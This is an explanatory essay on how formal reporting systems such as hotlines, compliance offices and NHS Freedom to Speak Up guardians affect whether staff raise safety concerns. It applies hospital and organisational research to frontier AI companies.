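# How formal AI governance systems affect whether staff report safety concerns

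## How a reporting system can help or discourage people from speaking up

AI governance is the set of policies, offices and laws that determine how a company builds and releases artificial intelligence, who can stop a release, and whom staff should tell when something looks wrong. Much of it is only a few years old at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. One of its purposes is to get bad news to people who can act on it. An engineer who sees a colleague cut a safety test short usually knows about it before any executive does, and the company can respond only if the engineer tells someone.

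Hotlines, compliance teams and reporting duties do not obviously make staff more likely to report safety concerns. They can protect people who speak up, but they can also turn an informal remark to a manager into a formal case, and that prospect will deter some people from making the remark. Few measurements exist from inside AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, spaceflight, aviation and ordinary corporations, so applying it to AI requires inference.

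### Voice, silence and channels

Researchers use the word *voice* for raising a problem, concern or idea at work with someone who could act on it. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, in *Speaking Up in Groups* (2011), call it "discretionary communication". People can choose whether to speak up, and those who keep quiet about a worry usually leave no trace of having had it. *Silence* means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it, which includes complaining only to friends who can't, but not failing to notice a problem.

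A *formal channel* is a defined route for concerns, such as a hotline, a form or a designated officer, with set steps for handling reports. *Informal voice* is raising a concern without starting a procedure, for example by talking to a manager, asking a question in a meeting or posting in a chat channel. *Whistleblowing* is telling someone who can act, inside or outside the organisation, about suspected wrongdoing or danger. *Retaliation* is harmful treatment of a person because they raised a concern, from dismissal to being given dull assignments or left off invitations.

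Research on employee voice is split between two groups of scholars who rarely read each other's work, according to Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison (2020) in *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice*. Scholars of industrial relations study unions, grievance procedures and other formal structures, and mostly ignore face-to-face talk. Scholars of organisational behaviour study how individuals decide whether to speak to their boss. They usually treat whistleblowing as a separate subject and have taken little interest in whether formal mechanisms enable or stifle voice. Morrison's later review of 158 papers covers informal, upward communication and excludes external whistleblowing, according to The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence*. The best-developed psychological research on speaking up is therefore about conversations, and applying it to hotlines is partly guesswork.

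### Formal governance in an AI company

The central document is usually a *safety framework*, a company's written policy on which dangerous model abilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve against 65 weighted criteria and notes that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists internal and external oversight among the features the policies share. Employees can now tie some of their concerns to a published policy, so a skipped test that was once a disagreement about method may now be a breach of that policy.

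OpenAI has all the usual people and offices to support the framework. Its compliance team coordinates the handling of reports, and AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, notes that the company now has a separate reporting category for "AI Safety Concerns". In April 2024 OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, a hotline where staff can report anonymously at any hour if they would rather not go to a manager, human resources, compliance or the lawyers. At the top is a board committee. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and it can join the full board in delaying a release until a concern is addressed. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's oversight as covering all of OpenAI.

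OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to use "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible" and offers formal routes for matters that may break a law or a policy or create a serious safety risk. The formal routes are meant to supplement this dialogue, but how they affect it in practice is an empirical question.

### Two judgements before speaking

Someone with a concern has to guess whether it is safe to raise it and whether doing so will do any good. Elizabeth Morrison, a management scholar at New York University, built a model of employee voice around these guesses. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) describes the model as starting from a person's wish to help. The person then estimates the risk of a bad outcome (perceived safety) and the chance that speaking up will change anything (perceived efficacy).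 Both guesses appeared in the 26 hospital studies the paper reviewed. Nurses and doctors feared reprisals, conflict and looking incompetent, and some expected that nobody would act.

The reasons people give for staying silent are often milder and more social than "retaliation" suggests. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and 34 of them recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. Asked why, 30% mentioned fear of being labelled a "troublemaker", "complainer" or similar, and 27.5% mentioned damage to relationships they relied on. Another 25% thought speaking up would be futile, 22.5% feared losing a job or promotion, and 20% worried about harming somebody else. Most gave more than one reason. The sample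 was small and came from part-time management students, so the percentages are rough. The order is still informative, because even a company that forbids managers to dismiss someone for raising a concern can't easily stop colleagues from being annoyed with that person.

Futility may matter more than those figures imply. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a column for industrial and organisational psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear. Futility and fear also seem to have different effects. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (2021) pools earlier studies and finds only a weak negative correlation between voice and silence, about −0.15, so a person who speaks up a lot may also hold a lot back. Belief that speaking up will have an impact is associated mainly with more voice, while psychological safety, the sense that one can take a risk in front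 of others without being punished, is associated mainly with less silence. A six-month panel study found the same pattern. If it also holds for formal systems, a company that bans retaliation but sets no deadline for replies has addressed fear but not futility.

All this makes the decision sound like a calculation, and often it is closer to a reflex. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or out of place. They measured five:

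- the boss will take criticism of a process as criticism of the boss;
- one needs solid data or a solution before saying anything;
- one should not go over the boss's head;
- one should not embarrass the boss in front of others;
- speaking up has bad consequences for a career.

These beliefs helped predict silence even after accounting for other known factors. They also keep people from sharing harmless messages. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson recalls more than 230 interviews at a multinational technology company, where people withheld ideas for improvement as well as bad news. *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’* takes the research to show that employees typically consult such beliefs, not the formal system, when deciding whether to speak up. That is a strong reading, but if it is even partly right, a new hotline does little until people have seen somebody use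 it without being harmed.

Beliefs about speaking up also vary between groups in the same organization. Morrison and colleagues surveyed 253 engineers in 42 work groups, all in one division of a chemical company in India, and asked how safe and effective group members thought it was to speak up. Group averages ranged from 2.86 to 5.79 on a seven-point scale, although everyone presumably heard the same messages from senior management. Group leaders separately rated how much each member spoke up. Engineers spoke up more in groups that saw it as safe and effective, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own satisfaction and attachment to the group. More attached engineers also spoke up more, but the difference was much larger in those groups. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it can't show whether these beliefs led people to speak up or whether speaking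 freely taught groups that it was safe. Still, the variation between groups makes it unlikely that a single company-wide policy would make all staff equally willing to speak up.

### What a formal system can add, and what it can take away

Formal systems can protect people who speak up. A ban on retaliation makes speaking up less risky, and anonymity reduces the risk further, though by less in a small team where only three people could have known about a given test. Formal systems can also designate an officer to receive concerns, which gives someone with an unapproachable boss another person to tell. Of the 40 employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 27% could speak only to certain people or only about certain issues. By contrast, *Why Talking Is Not Cheap* observes that when health workers complain informally to one another, their complaints can pass for gossip and never reach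 anyone who could change things.

Staff have less reason to think reporting is pointless if the recipient must acknowledge a report, look into it and reply by a certain date. A written record makes it harder for a manager to deny later that anyone raised the concern, and it gives the reporter some evidence if they are punished for speaking up. It also lets an investigator notice when several teams have separately described the same odd behaviour in a model.

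Some evidence from hospitals suggests that formal support helps staff speak up. Okuyama and colleagues cite research in which nurses were more willing to question doctors when hospital policy openly backed them. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, interviews with 67 staff and leaders in 2014 found both fear and a sense of futility. *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* describes how managers responded by coordinating and formalising the handling of disruptive behaviour, sharing the interview findings, training leaders and teaching people to hold difficult conversations. Because the four measures ran together, it is impossible to tell how much the formal one contributed.

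The same features can also discourage people from speaking up. A fair procedure needs evidence, and a form with boxes for date, incident and rule broken is poorly suited to recording *soft intelligence*, meaning hunches, partial observations and unease that are hard to document but may point to a real danger. The demand for proof reinforces people's existing belief that they need solid data before speaking up. A formal report also takes the matter out of the reporter's hands. Someone who wanted a colleague to be more careful may set off an investigation into whether the colleague should keep their job. *Making soft intelligence hard* (Martin, Aveling and colleagues, 2018) found that worries about lacking proof and losing control of the matter kept staff quiet in three teaching hospitals.

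Having an office for concerns can also discourage people from speaking up, because other staff may feel that concerns are that office's responsibility. Okuyama and colleagues report one study in which relying on other team members to catch mistakes seemed to weaken clinicians' own sense of responsibility. The study is only weak evidence here, because it had very few participants from some specialties and dealt with colleagues rather than compliance teams. But something similar could happen in an AI company if a researcher assumes that the safety team has seen an odd result, while the safety team assumes that the researcher would have reported it.

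Written rules encourage staff to report some concerns but can discourage them from reporting others. A framework that names certain dangerous abilities shows staff which concerns the company wants to hear about, but it can also suggest that anything else is outside the system. An employee who notices a new and puzzling behaviour may find no category for it and conclude that there is nothing to report. The rules also don't help when a group has fallen into normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because earlier ones didn't lead to disaster.

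The effect of legalistic distance is harder to document. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* draws on 89 interviews at a technology company and concludes that leaders at many levels, from supervisors to senior managers, shape what employees believe about speaking up. If employees learn from how leaders react, a channel that runs through lawyers and investigators removes those reactions. Confidentiality protects the reporter but also hides the cases that ended well, while everyone on the team can see a sudden departure. Milliken and colleagues found that employees learned to stay silent partly by watching what happened to others. A confidential system could therefore, in principle, treat most reporters decently and still get a bad reputation, though no study here tests this directly.

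### When formal reports crowd out conversation

*Crowding out* occurs when a formal system reduces informal reporting, or the motive to speak up, by more than it adds in formal reports. Measured by reports, it has occurred if the new system increases the number of concerns people raise formally in a given period but reduces the total number they raise, formally or informally, counting each concern once. Motive is a separate question, which experimenters have tested with rewards and legal duties.

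Suppose a company's staff notice 200 concerns in a year. They report 20 to the hotline, take 100 to their managers, and keep 80 to themselves. The company then introduces a new reporting system. The next year staff again notice 200 concerns, and the hotline receives 60. Whether the new system got staff to speak up more depends on how many of the 200 they still kept to themselves, a number the hotline's operators never see.

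| | Hotline (*F*) | Managers (*I*) | Known concerns (*F + I*) | Kept silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| After, with crowding out | 60 | 50 | 110 | 90 |
| After, without crowding out | 60 | 80 | 140 | 60 |

In the middle row, the company knows about ten fewer problems than before, even though hotline reports have tripled. In the bottom row, some conversations have moved to the hotline, but the company knows about more problems overall. A fall in informal voice therefore counts as crowding out only if it is larger than the rise in formal reports.

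Crowding out can leave a company better off even when it hears fewer concerns, because one route may lead to action more often than the other. Suppose the company acts on 60% of hotline reports but managers act on only 30% of the concerns they hear. Before the change, the company dealt with 12 + 30 = 42 concerns. Afterwards, in the middle row, it deals with 36 + 15 = 51. With these figures, the company acts on more concerns after the change whenever a hotline report is more than 1.25 times as likely to lead to action as a conversation with a manager, because it gains 40 reports and loses 50 conversations. But the lost conversations may have been the early, vague ones that were easy to act on and that nobody would have written up, and *F + I* does not distinguish these from other concerns.

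### What a count of reports can tell

The number of reports depends on how many problems staff notice and what share of them they report through the channel. Companies and regulators can usually count the reports and little else, so they may misread the count as a measure of danger or of a healthy culture. If reports rise from 20 to 60 in a year, staff may have noticed 200 problems in both years but reported 30% of them instead of 10%. The same rise would occur if they still reported 10% but the number of problems grew from 200 to 600. The company could even have become safer, with problems falling from 200 to 100 and the share reported rising from 10% to 60%. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, and a company can always choose the more comfortable explanation, that there are fewer problems.

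Counts of reported errors can be a misleading measure of how well a team performs. In Edmondson's early research on hospital nursing teams, according to HR Magazine, members of the best teams felt able to speak up about medical errors, while nurses in less effective teams stayed silent about the errors they saw. Ranking those teams by reported errors could have put the best ones at the bottom.

To separate how much danger there is from how willing staff are to report it, someone has to measure one of the two independently. Auditors can look for problems whether or not anyone reported them, then check how many had come through the reporting channel. In a confidential survey, staff can say what they noticed but kept to themselves and whom they told about the rest, so the survey also captures concerns raised informally.

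### Five questions for any reporting system

1. **Who receives the report?** A direct manager, a lawyer, a board member and a regulator differ in what they can change, and in what they might prefer not to hear.
2. **What proof does the reporter need?** A system may accept a hunch, or it may in practice want a documented breach of a named rule.
3. **What happens to the reporter?** The written ban on retaliation is part of the answer. Lost trust, stalled careers and what colleagues saw happen to the last person are the rest of it.
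4. **Who answers?** Somebody may have a duty to investigate and reply by a certain date, or the report may simply vanish from the reporter's view.
5. **What happens to informal voice?** People may go on raising things with managers and in meetings, or they may start saving them for the form and then not fill it in.

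## Formal channels in three teaching hospitals

Few researchers have directly studied whether formal channels encourage staff to speak up or deter them. Martin and colleagues examined this question at three large teaching hospitals in two high-income countries. The first hospital commissioned the work after a serious case of harm to patients, to learn how to get staff to speak up. To see whether their findings held elsewhere, the researchers then added a similar hospital in the same country, which had already run a programme to improve its culture, and one abroad.

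Department heads emailed their staff an invitation to take part, and 329 people replied through a confidential website. The researchers interviewed the 165 people they could arrange a time with. Of these, 57 were leaders or senior managers and 108 were frontline staff, including nurses, physicians, clerks and housekeepers. Interviewers asked how people raised worries about patient safety. The team then compared the transcripts, revising its list of themes as it went.

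This design can show how people explain their silence, but not how often they are silent. Participants chose to take part, and the researchers relied on their accounts without observing their behaviour. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the same interviews, explains that the researchers can't give a response rate because they don't know how many people received the email. All three hospitals were trying hard to improve their safety culture, and Martin and colleagues think it plausible that the problems they found are at least as bad in places that try less.

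Staff at all three hospitals could file incident reports online, answer surveys, speak at the conferences where doctors review deaths and complications, or go to someone senior. Leaders said they wanted to hear about even minor concerns. Yet people at every level believed that much of what staff knew never reached management. Some of the reasons were familiar, such as reporting taking effort or seeming futile. The researchers set those aside to study how the formal systems contributed to the problem.

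### From a worry to a case

A medical director at the first hospital said that when a receptionist mentions that something wasn't right and might happen again, the "pretty much universal response" is to agree and tell the receptionist to fill out an incident report. The director is taking the concern seriously, but the receptionist, who has already raised it in conversation, now has to put it in writing.

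Leaders said they next establish the facts by interviewing each person involved, taking notes, reading the notes back for agreement and then hearing the other side. They did this partly to be fair and partly to protect themselves and the hospital. A complaint about a colleague can end in a lawsuit, a union dispute or a counter-accusation of bullying, and a manager without a record is in a weak position in any of these. One senior nurse said that without documents or a direct witness, the accused person would deny everything and the manager would be stuck.

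Frontline staff understood this, so some of them gathered evidence themselves before they said anything. One health professional began logging a colleague's behaviour by date and time. An administrator spoke of doing "real homework" before raising a point. People with only a bad feeling have nothing to log, but the hospital needs their soft intelligence most because nobody else has noticed anything yet.

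Staff who speak up also become partly responsible for an outcome they cannot predict. A nurse at the first hospital did not want to cause somebody to be fired. Others feared that an inquiry would damage working relationships or lead to a penalty out of proportion to the problem.

Finally, formal systems are designed to reach a resolution. Managers want to fix a process, correct a person or clear them, and some worries are too vague for any of that. A physician who had never raised a concern formally gave reasons such as that the ward might have been short-staffed, or that the order for a blood test might never have arrived. Martin and colleagues call the information that staff hold back "forbidden knowledge", because it is dangerous to know or to share.

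### Faulty equipment and faulty colleagues

Staff were much more comfortable reporting a broken machine or a failing system than a person. A professor at the first hospital thought people were fairly comfortable raising factual matters, such as a medication arriving in the wrong dose, but said that personal behaviour would never come up on a safety round. System faults felt factual and fixable, and staff could report them without accusing anyone. One worker reported a normal laboratory result that had arrived two days late, because the next late result might be abnormal.

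Conduct was harder to judge and to report. In their second analysis of the interviews, Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that people asked themselves whether a lapse was forgivable, for instance because the colleague was exhausted after a hundred-hour week or still learning. People also hesitated when everyone around them treated the behaviour as normal. One worker asked a nursing team leader to speak to a doctor about something that looked plainly wrong, but the team leader declined, saying that was just how the doctor was.

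If the same split exists in an AI company, engineers will readily report a broken test script but hesitate to report a colleague who seems to be picking flattering results. This is an inference from hospitals, but a safety team would probably want the second kind of report most.

The second analysis also shows that formal channels don't explain all of the silence. One frontline worker watched a doctor insert a chest drain while the patient appeared to be in excruciating pain. The worker wondered whether to say something but kept quiet because they had never put one in themselves. They could have spoken to the doctor directly but doubted that they were entitled to an opinion, so abolishing incident forms would not have helped.

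Equipment problems aren't easy to raise everywhere. According to *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces* (2026), staff in Romanian hospitals often accepted broken equipment, unreliable computers and understaffing as normal. They found it easier to challenge a colleague over something a protocol covered, such as a patient identity check, because the interruption was then seen as standard practice rather than personal criticism. Together with the findings from the three teaching hospitals, this suggests that people care less about whether the problem is a machine or a person than about whether raising it will look like an accusation and whether anyone is likely to fix it.

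The Romanian study also suggests that few safety episodes may reach a formal system. Staff formally reported one of the 12 episodes that the researchers examined. Another produced some security paperwork, and the other ten stayed outside the incident system altogether. Staff usually corrected near misses on the spot, talked them over and made a small rule for the team. That was quick, but the rest of the hospital learned nothing from it.

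### How some leaders got to hear things

Some managers in Martin's hospitals did hear about awkward matters early. They separated gathering information from acting on it, so staff could mention something about a colleague without assuming that a formal process would follow. They had also built trust beforehand. A physician at the first hospital found that sit-down talks about patient safety tended to get stilted, and that difficult conversations had become easier simply after being there long enough to know people.

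An administrator described a manager who would listen without ridicule, suggest looking at the matter objectively and, if necessary, take it up the hierarchy as something "my people" had identified. This solves two of the problems, because the manager turns the worry into a case and the person who raised it is no longer alone in front of the people who will judge it.

Martin and colleagues describe their evidence for these methods as hints, and they did not observe any of the conversations. Carolyn Tarrant and colleagues observed people at work for more than 900 hours and interviewed 98 people across 19 English intensive care units. As summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, they found that staff had many informal ways of raising concerns and that these often worked. Most chances to catch a problem probably come up in routine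 work, well before anyone would think of whistleblowing.

Informal handling also has risks. Two trainee doctors at one of Martin's hospitals independently noticed that the senior physician in their clinic smelt of alcohol. They spent about three days asking each other what to do before they told their programme director. Having an ally probably made it easier to report, but three days is a long delay when a doctor may be drunk at work. In another case, colleagues discussed a doctor's competence at length and pointed out errors, but hesitated to take formal action because a career was at stake. A group used to settling things locally can end up tolerating conduct that it ought to stop, and a leader who belongs to the group may not notice.

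For this reason, Martin and colleagues do not recommend replacing the formal systems, which they call vital. They suggest supporting local problem-solving while setting clear standards of conduct, having a plan for escalation, and not letting a problem run on too long. They also think that making a reporting system more accessible, or telling staff that it exists for learning and not for blame, will never fully remove staff's reluctance to use it for worries they are unsure about.

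They draw here on the distinction Sitkin and Roth (1993) make, in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, between trust that someone will do a task reliably and trust that they share one's values. Formal rules and contracts can help with reliability, but they do nothing for people who suspect that the other side wants different things, and the distance they add may create demand for more rules. Sitkin and Roth's example is how organisations responded to employees with HIV/AIDS, which is far from incident reporting, but the distinction carries over fairly well. A deadline for replies can persuade staff that someone will process their report, but not that management wants to hear it.

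### What one hospital did next

The first hospital was almost certainly Johns Hopkins Medicine. *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* reports the same numbers of replies and interviews for a study there, and the two studies share several researchers. The hospital's leaders learned that formal channels were discouraging people from reporting, and responded by making the channels more formal, or at least better organised.

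Staff complained about "untouchables", mostly senior physicians who behaved badly with impunity because they held power or brought in revenue. Informal talks with a manager do little about someone the manager fears. The existing channels were also tedious and confusing, and they used different definitions of disruptive behaviour. Staff were therefore deterred partly by bad design, which a hospital can fix, and partly by formality itself.

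The main part of the response was a programme, Safe at Hopkins, that works outside the normal hierarchy. Its staff first discuss a concern in general terms, without identifying anyone, and conduct a structured review only if one seems warranted. A separate committee looks for patterns across incident reports, staff surveys and informal remarks, but has no power to investigate or discipline anyone. In both cases, the hospital separated hearing concerns from punishing people, as Martin and colleagues had seen good managers do informally.

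Over two years the programme handled 382 reports of disruptive behaviour and carried out 55 in-depth reviews. Nine people eventually lost their positions of power, and the hospital referred most of the others for additional support. These numbers might reassure a nurse who worries that any report will get a colleague fired.

Nobody has formally evaluated the programme, and the published account gives no comparable count from before it. Several people had also come forward after leaders shared the interview findings at open meetings, so publicity may explain some of the reporting. Even so, hundreds of Hopkins staff used the programme, which is evidence against the idea that staff will always avoid a formal channel when the concern is about a colleague.

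### When staff report instead of talking

Nurses in South Korea seem to do the opposite of what Martin's participants described. For *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety*, Jeong and Kim (2023) interviewed 12 nurses from five hospitals in one city and concluded that Korean nurses mainly report problems through the official system instead of speaking up directly.

This could be crowding out, but the interviews fit another explanation at least as well: hierarchy had already ruled out direct conversation. One unit manager said that she could now correct a doctor who skipped a sterile technique, but that as a new nurse she "couldn't say anything". Others said that correcting a colleague looked like meddling. The official system may have given junior nurses a way to raise concerns when they had none before. Jeong and Kim have no information on how nurses behaved before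 the system existed, so their study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Their sample is also odd for the purpose. Nursing departments recommended the participants, seven of the 12 worked in quality improvement, and they averaged more than nine years' experience in patient safety. They probably knew the reporting system well, and even some of them noted its drawbacks. One contrasted the money and time it takes to improve anything through a report with the immediate effect of speaking up.

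The quality of the channel matters too. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (2026) surveyed operating-room nurses in China. Nurses who rated their reporting system one standard deviation higher had more than twice the odds of having formally reported a near miss, after adjustment for other factors. Part of this association is circular, because only nurses who report can get feedback on a report. But nurses who knew how to report and found it easy also reported more. The survey counted only formal near-miss reports, so it can't show whether those nurses talked to one another more or less.

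Staff seem to learn to stop raising concerns when formal channels work poorly. In interviews for *The ideal-reality gap* (2026), nurse middle managers complained of complicated forms and unanswered proposals. One was reluctant to keep raising the same unresolved issue for fear of seeming a nuisance, even though a manager presumably has an easier time being heard than the nurses on the ward.

### Drug errors in eight hospital units

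Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors used the same procedure for finding errors in every unit, while the managers differed. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily, and collected confidential written reports. The rate of errors that had harmed patients or could have done so ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

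Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher detected error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. She suspected that staff in the highly rated units were more willing to report errors, not that they made more of them. If so, coaching should correlate most strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports. The correlation was 0.79 for those errors and 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance, for errors that investigators also found in the charts.

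A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. The differences showed in how nurses talked. A nurse in one of the punitive units recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

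With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also accepts that her data can't separate errors made from errors detected, an ambiguity that affects any count of reports.

Later research often suggests the opposite. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* (2021) covered six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes among nurses to fewer errors. Several of these relied on nurses' own accounts, so they don't refute Edmondson. A good climate could both prevent errors and reveal more of those that remain, in which case the net result would depend on how researchers count errors. If Edmondson's interpretation is right, though, a confidential channel can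 yield very different amounts of information in two units of the same hospital, depending on who runs each unit.

### The 2026 review of whistleblowing in healthcare

In *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak (2026) reviewed 14 empirical studies of how healthcare organisations handle whistleblowing, which they found by searching five databases. They conclude that staff need both formal channels and informal opportunities to talk. They also found that formal procedures can stifle disclosure, especially of less concrete worries.

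The agreement between those studies is weaker support than it looks. The review's 14 papers include Martin's study and the Johns Hopkins case study, so some interviews are counted twice. Graham Martin and Mary Dixon-Woods co-wrote four of the 14. Eight come from the United Kingdom, and several of those concern Freedom to Speak Up guardians, the staff English health service organisations appoint to receive concerns.

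The review also contains complaints about too little formality. In some organisations staff assumed a reporting system existed when it didn't, and in others they had never heard of the one they had. Some of the studies recommended a designated officer in each hospital, and one found that an anonymous option made people more willing to disclose misconduct. These findings are more consistent with Martin's narrower claim about vague worries and colleagues than with a general warning against formal channels.

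Ten of the 14 studies are purely qualitative. Järvinen and colleagues found no randomised trials and no quasi-experiments, such as a comparison of similar hospitals with and without a new channel. So none of the studies measured whether adding a formal channel raises or lowers the total number of concerns staff pass on.

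## Freedom to Speak Up guardians in the English health service

From October 2016, every trust (a public body that runs hospitals or other health services) in England's National Health Service (NHS) had to have a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, a designated person to hear staff concerns. Guardians have reported their cases nationally since 2017, so England has several years of case numbers, which the interview studies of hospitals lack. Nobody counted the concerns that staff raised in ordinary conversation.

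### From Mid Staffordshire to a guardian in every trust

Between 2005 and 2009, Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust gave some patients very poor basic care. Sir Robert Francis, a barrister, led the public inquiry and then a wider review, *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015), of how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. He found that people kept quiet because they feared repercussions and felt that speaking up was futile. The government responded with legal protection for whistleblowers, new guidance on investigating serious incidents, and a requirement that each trust appoint a guardian and pay for the post itself (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2018, *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*).

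Staff can raise a concern with a guardian if their manager hasn't dealt with it or they don't feel able to go to their manager. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Being a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian*, the guardian thanks the person, makes sure somebody responds to the issue, and tells the person what the organisation did about it. Guardians also look for what stops other staff from speaking up. They mostly can't fix a problem themselves, so they depend on managers to act.

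Guardians are a formal channel, but staff start with a confidential conversation rather than a form. That ought to make it easier to raise the kind of vague worries that staff in the three teaching hospitals kept to themselves.

### What staff brought to the guardians

The National Guardian's Office, a small body, trained the guardians and collected their figures. Its last annual report, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), contains the full series of these figures.

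| Year (April to March) | Cases | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | +73% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | +32% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | +26% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 0% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | +24% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | +28% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | +19% |
| 2025/26, first half only | 18,113 | 0% on the same half of 2024/25 |

The number of reports also rises when there is more to complain about, so its growth can't establish either of the conclusions officials have drawn from it. In the foreword to the office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a minister took the record total as a sign of the network's "continuing and growing value", and the office itself saw increased confidence in the system.

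Only 17.0% of cases (3,083) in the first half of 2025/26 involved patient safety or the quality of care. By comparison, 41.6% involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, 39.2% involved workers' own safety or wellbeing, and 17.7% involved bullying or harassment. These categories overlap, and a ward where staff bully each other is probably unsafe. Still, anyone who sets up such a channel to learn about technical dangers should expect many complaints about how people treat one another. The same could easily happen with an AI company's safety hotline, though this is an inference.

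Guardians are also a minor channel for reporting safety problems in the NHS. Staff filed about 2.2 million incident reports in 2022, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), or nearly 90 for every case brought to a guardian in 2022/23.

Workers who used the guardians seem fairly satisfied. Of the 5,304 who gave feedback in the first half of 2025/26, 74.1% said they would speak up again. But there were more than three times as many cases as replies, and the views of those who didn't reply are unknown. Signs of retaliation, which the NHS calls detriment, appeared in 2.6% of cases. That figure excludes workers who didn't contact a guardian because they feared retaliation.

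### Feeling safe and expecting action

NHS staff are invited to complete a survey every autumn. In 2025, 766,285 people responded, 49% of those invited, according to the official NHS Staff Survey (2026) briefing. Four questions make up a speaking-up score from 0 to 10. Two ask whether staff feel safe raising concerns, one about unsafe clinical practice and one about anything that concerns them. The other two ask whether they are confident that the organisation would address the concern.

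The score fell from 6.45 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, the lowest in five years. All four answers got worse, and most of the decline was in confidence that organisations would act. The share of staff who felt safe raising unsafe clinical practice fell from 71.56% to 71.10%, while the share who trusted their organisation to deal with it fell from 56.82% to 55.49% (NHS Providers, *NHS Staff Survey results 2025*, 2026). For concerns of any kind, 60.29% felt safe to speak and only 47.59% expected anything to happen.

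The National Guardian's Office calls this difference the "action gap". By subtraction, at least 15.6% of respondents felt safe raising a clinical danger but weren't confident that anyone would deal with it. Some of them may have had no opinion, since only those who agreed count as confident. In Morrison's model, the NHS has done better on perceived safety than on perceived efficacy. Guardians can offer confidentiality from their first day, but they have no power to make a department fix a problem such as an unworkable rota.

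The year-on-year changes are small, such as a fall of 0.08 on a ten-point scale. It may be more worrying that so little has improved. The charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) sees no significant improvement in recent years in the answers on reporting, speaking up and acting on safety concerns, despite the additional cases.

### Did the guardians crowd out conversation?

Use of the channel grew more than fivefold, and confidence in speaking up has recently fallen. This is roughly what one would expect if a formal system were crowding out staff raising concerns informally, but several more ordinary explanations would also fit.

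The timing fits poorly. Cases nearly doubled between 2021/22 and 2024/25, yet in early 2025 the office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) described the speaking-up culture as stagnant rather than worsening. The clear drop came in the autumn 2025 survey, after the number of cases had stopped growing. The share of staff who would recommend their organisation as a place to work also fell that year, from 60.79% to 58.05%, and measures of burnout and workload worsened. Staff who are losing faith in their employer in general will also expect less from it when they raise a concern.

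The network also grew, from 200 guardians in 2017, all of them in trusts, to 1,519 in March 2026, of whom only 417 worked in trusts. The rest served hospices, GP practices, private providers and other bodies. Cases per guardian averaged about 35 in 2017/18 and fewer than 30 in 2024/25, when there were more than 1,300 guardians. These averages are crude because many guardians are part-time, but they show that much of the growth in cases could have come from adding guardians. The national survey results cover only trusts, so the confidence scores and the case counts cover different sets of workplaces.

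There is no comparison group either, because every English trust had to have a guardian from the same date.

The NHS does not count concerns that staff raise informally, "in the moment", though Kline, in *Patient safety and speaking up*, treats them as a particularly good sign of whether a team is psychologically safe. The nearest substitute is a survey question on whether people's immediate manager is interested in listening when they describe the challenges they face. Agreement rose from 69.52% in 2021 to 72.65% in 2025, while the guardians' caseload was growing. This is weak evidence against the guardians crowding out informal concerns, since a manager can be a good listener and still hear fewer concerns than before.

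The size of the caseload also limits how many conversations with managers the guardians could have directly replaced. The NHS in England has more than 1.5 million employees. Even if every case in 2024/25 had replaced a conversation with a manager, that would be about one lost conversation a year for every 40 employees. To do more harm than that, guardians would have to affect staff who never contact them, possibly by leading them to think that difficult concerns are the guardian's job, and nobody has measured whether this happens.

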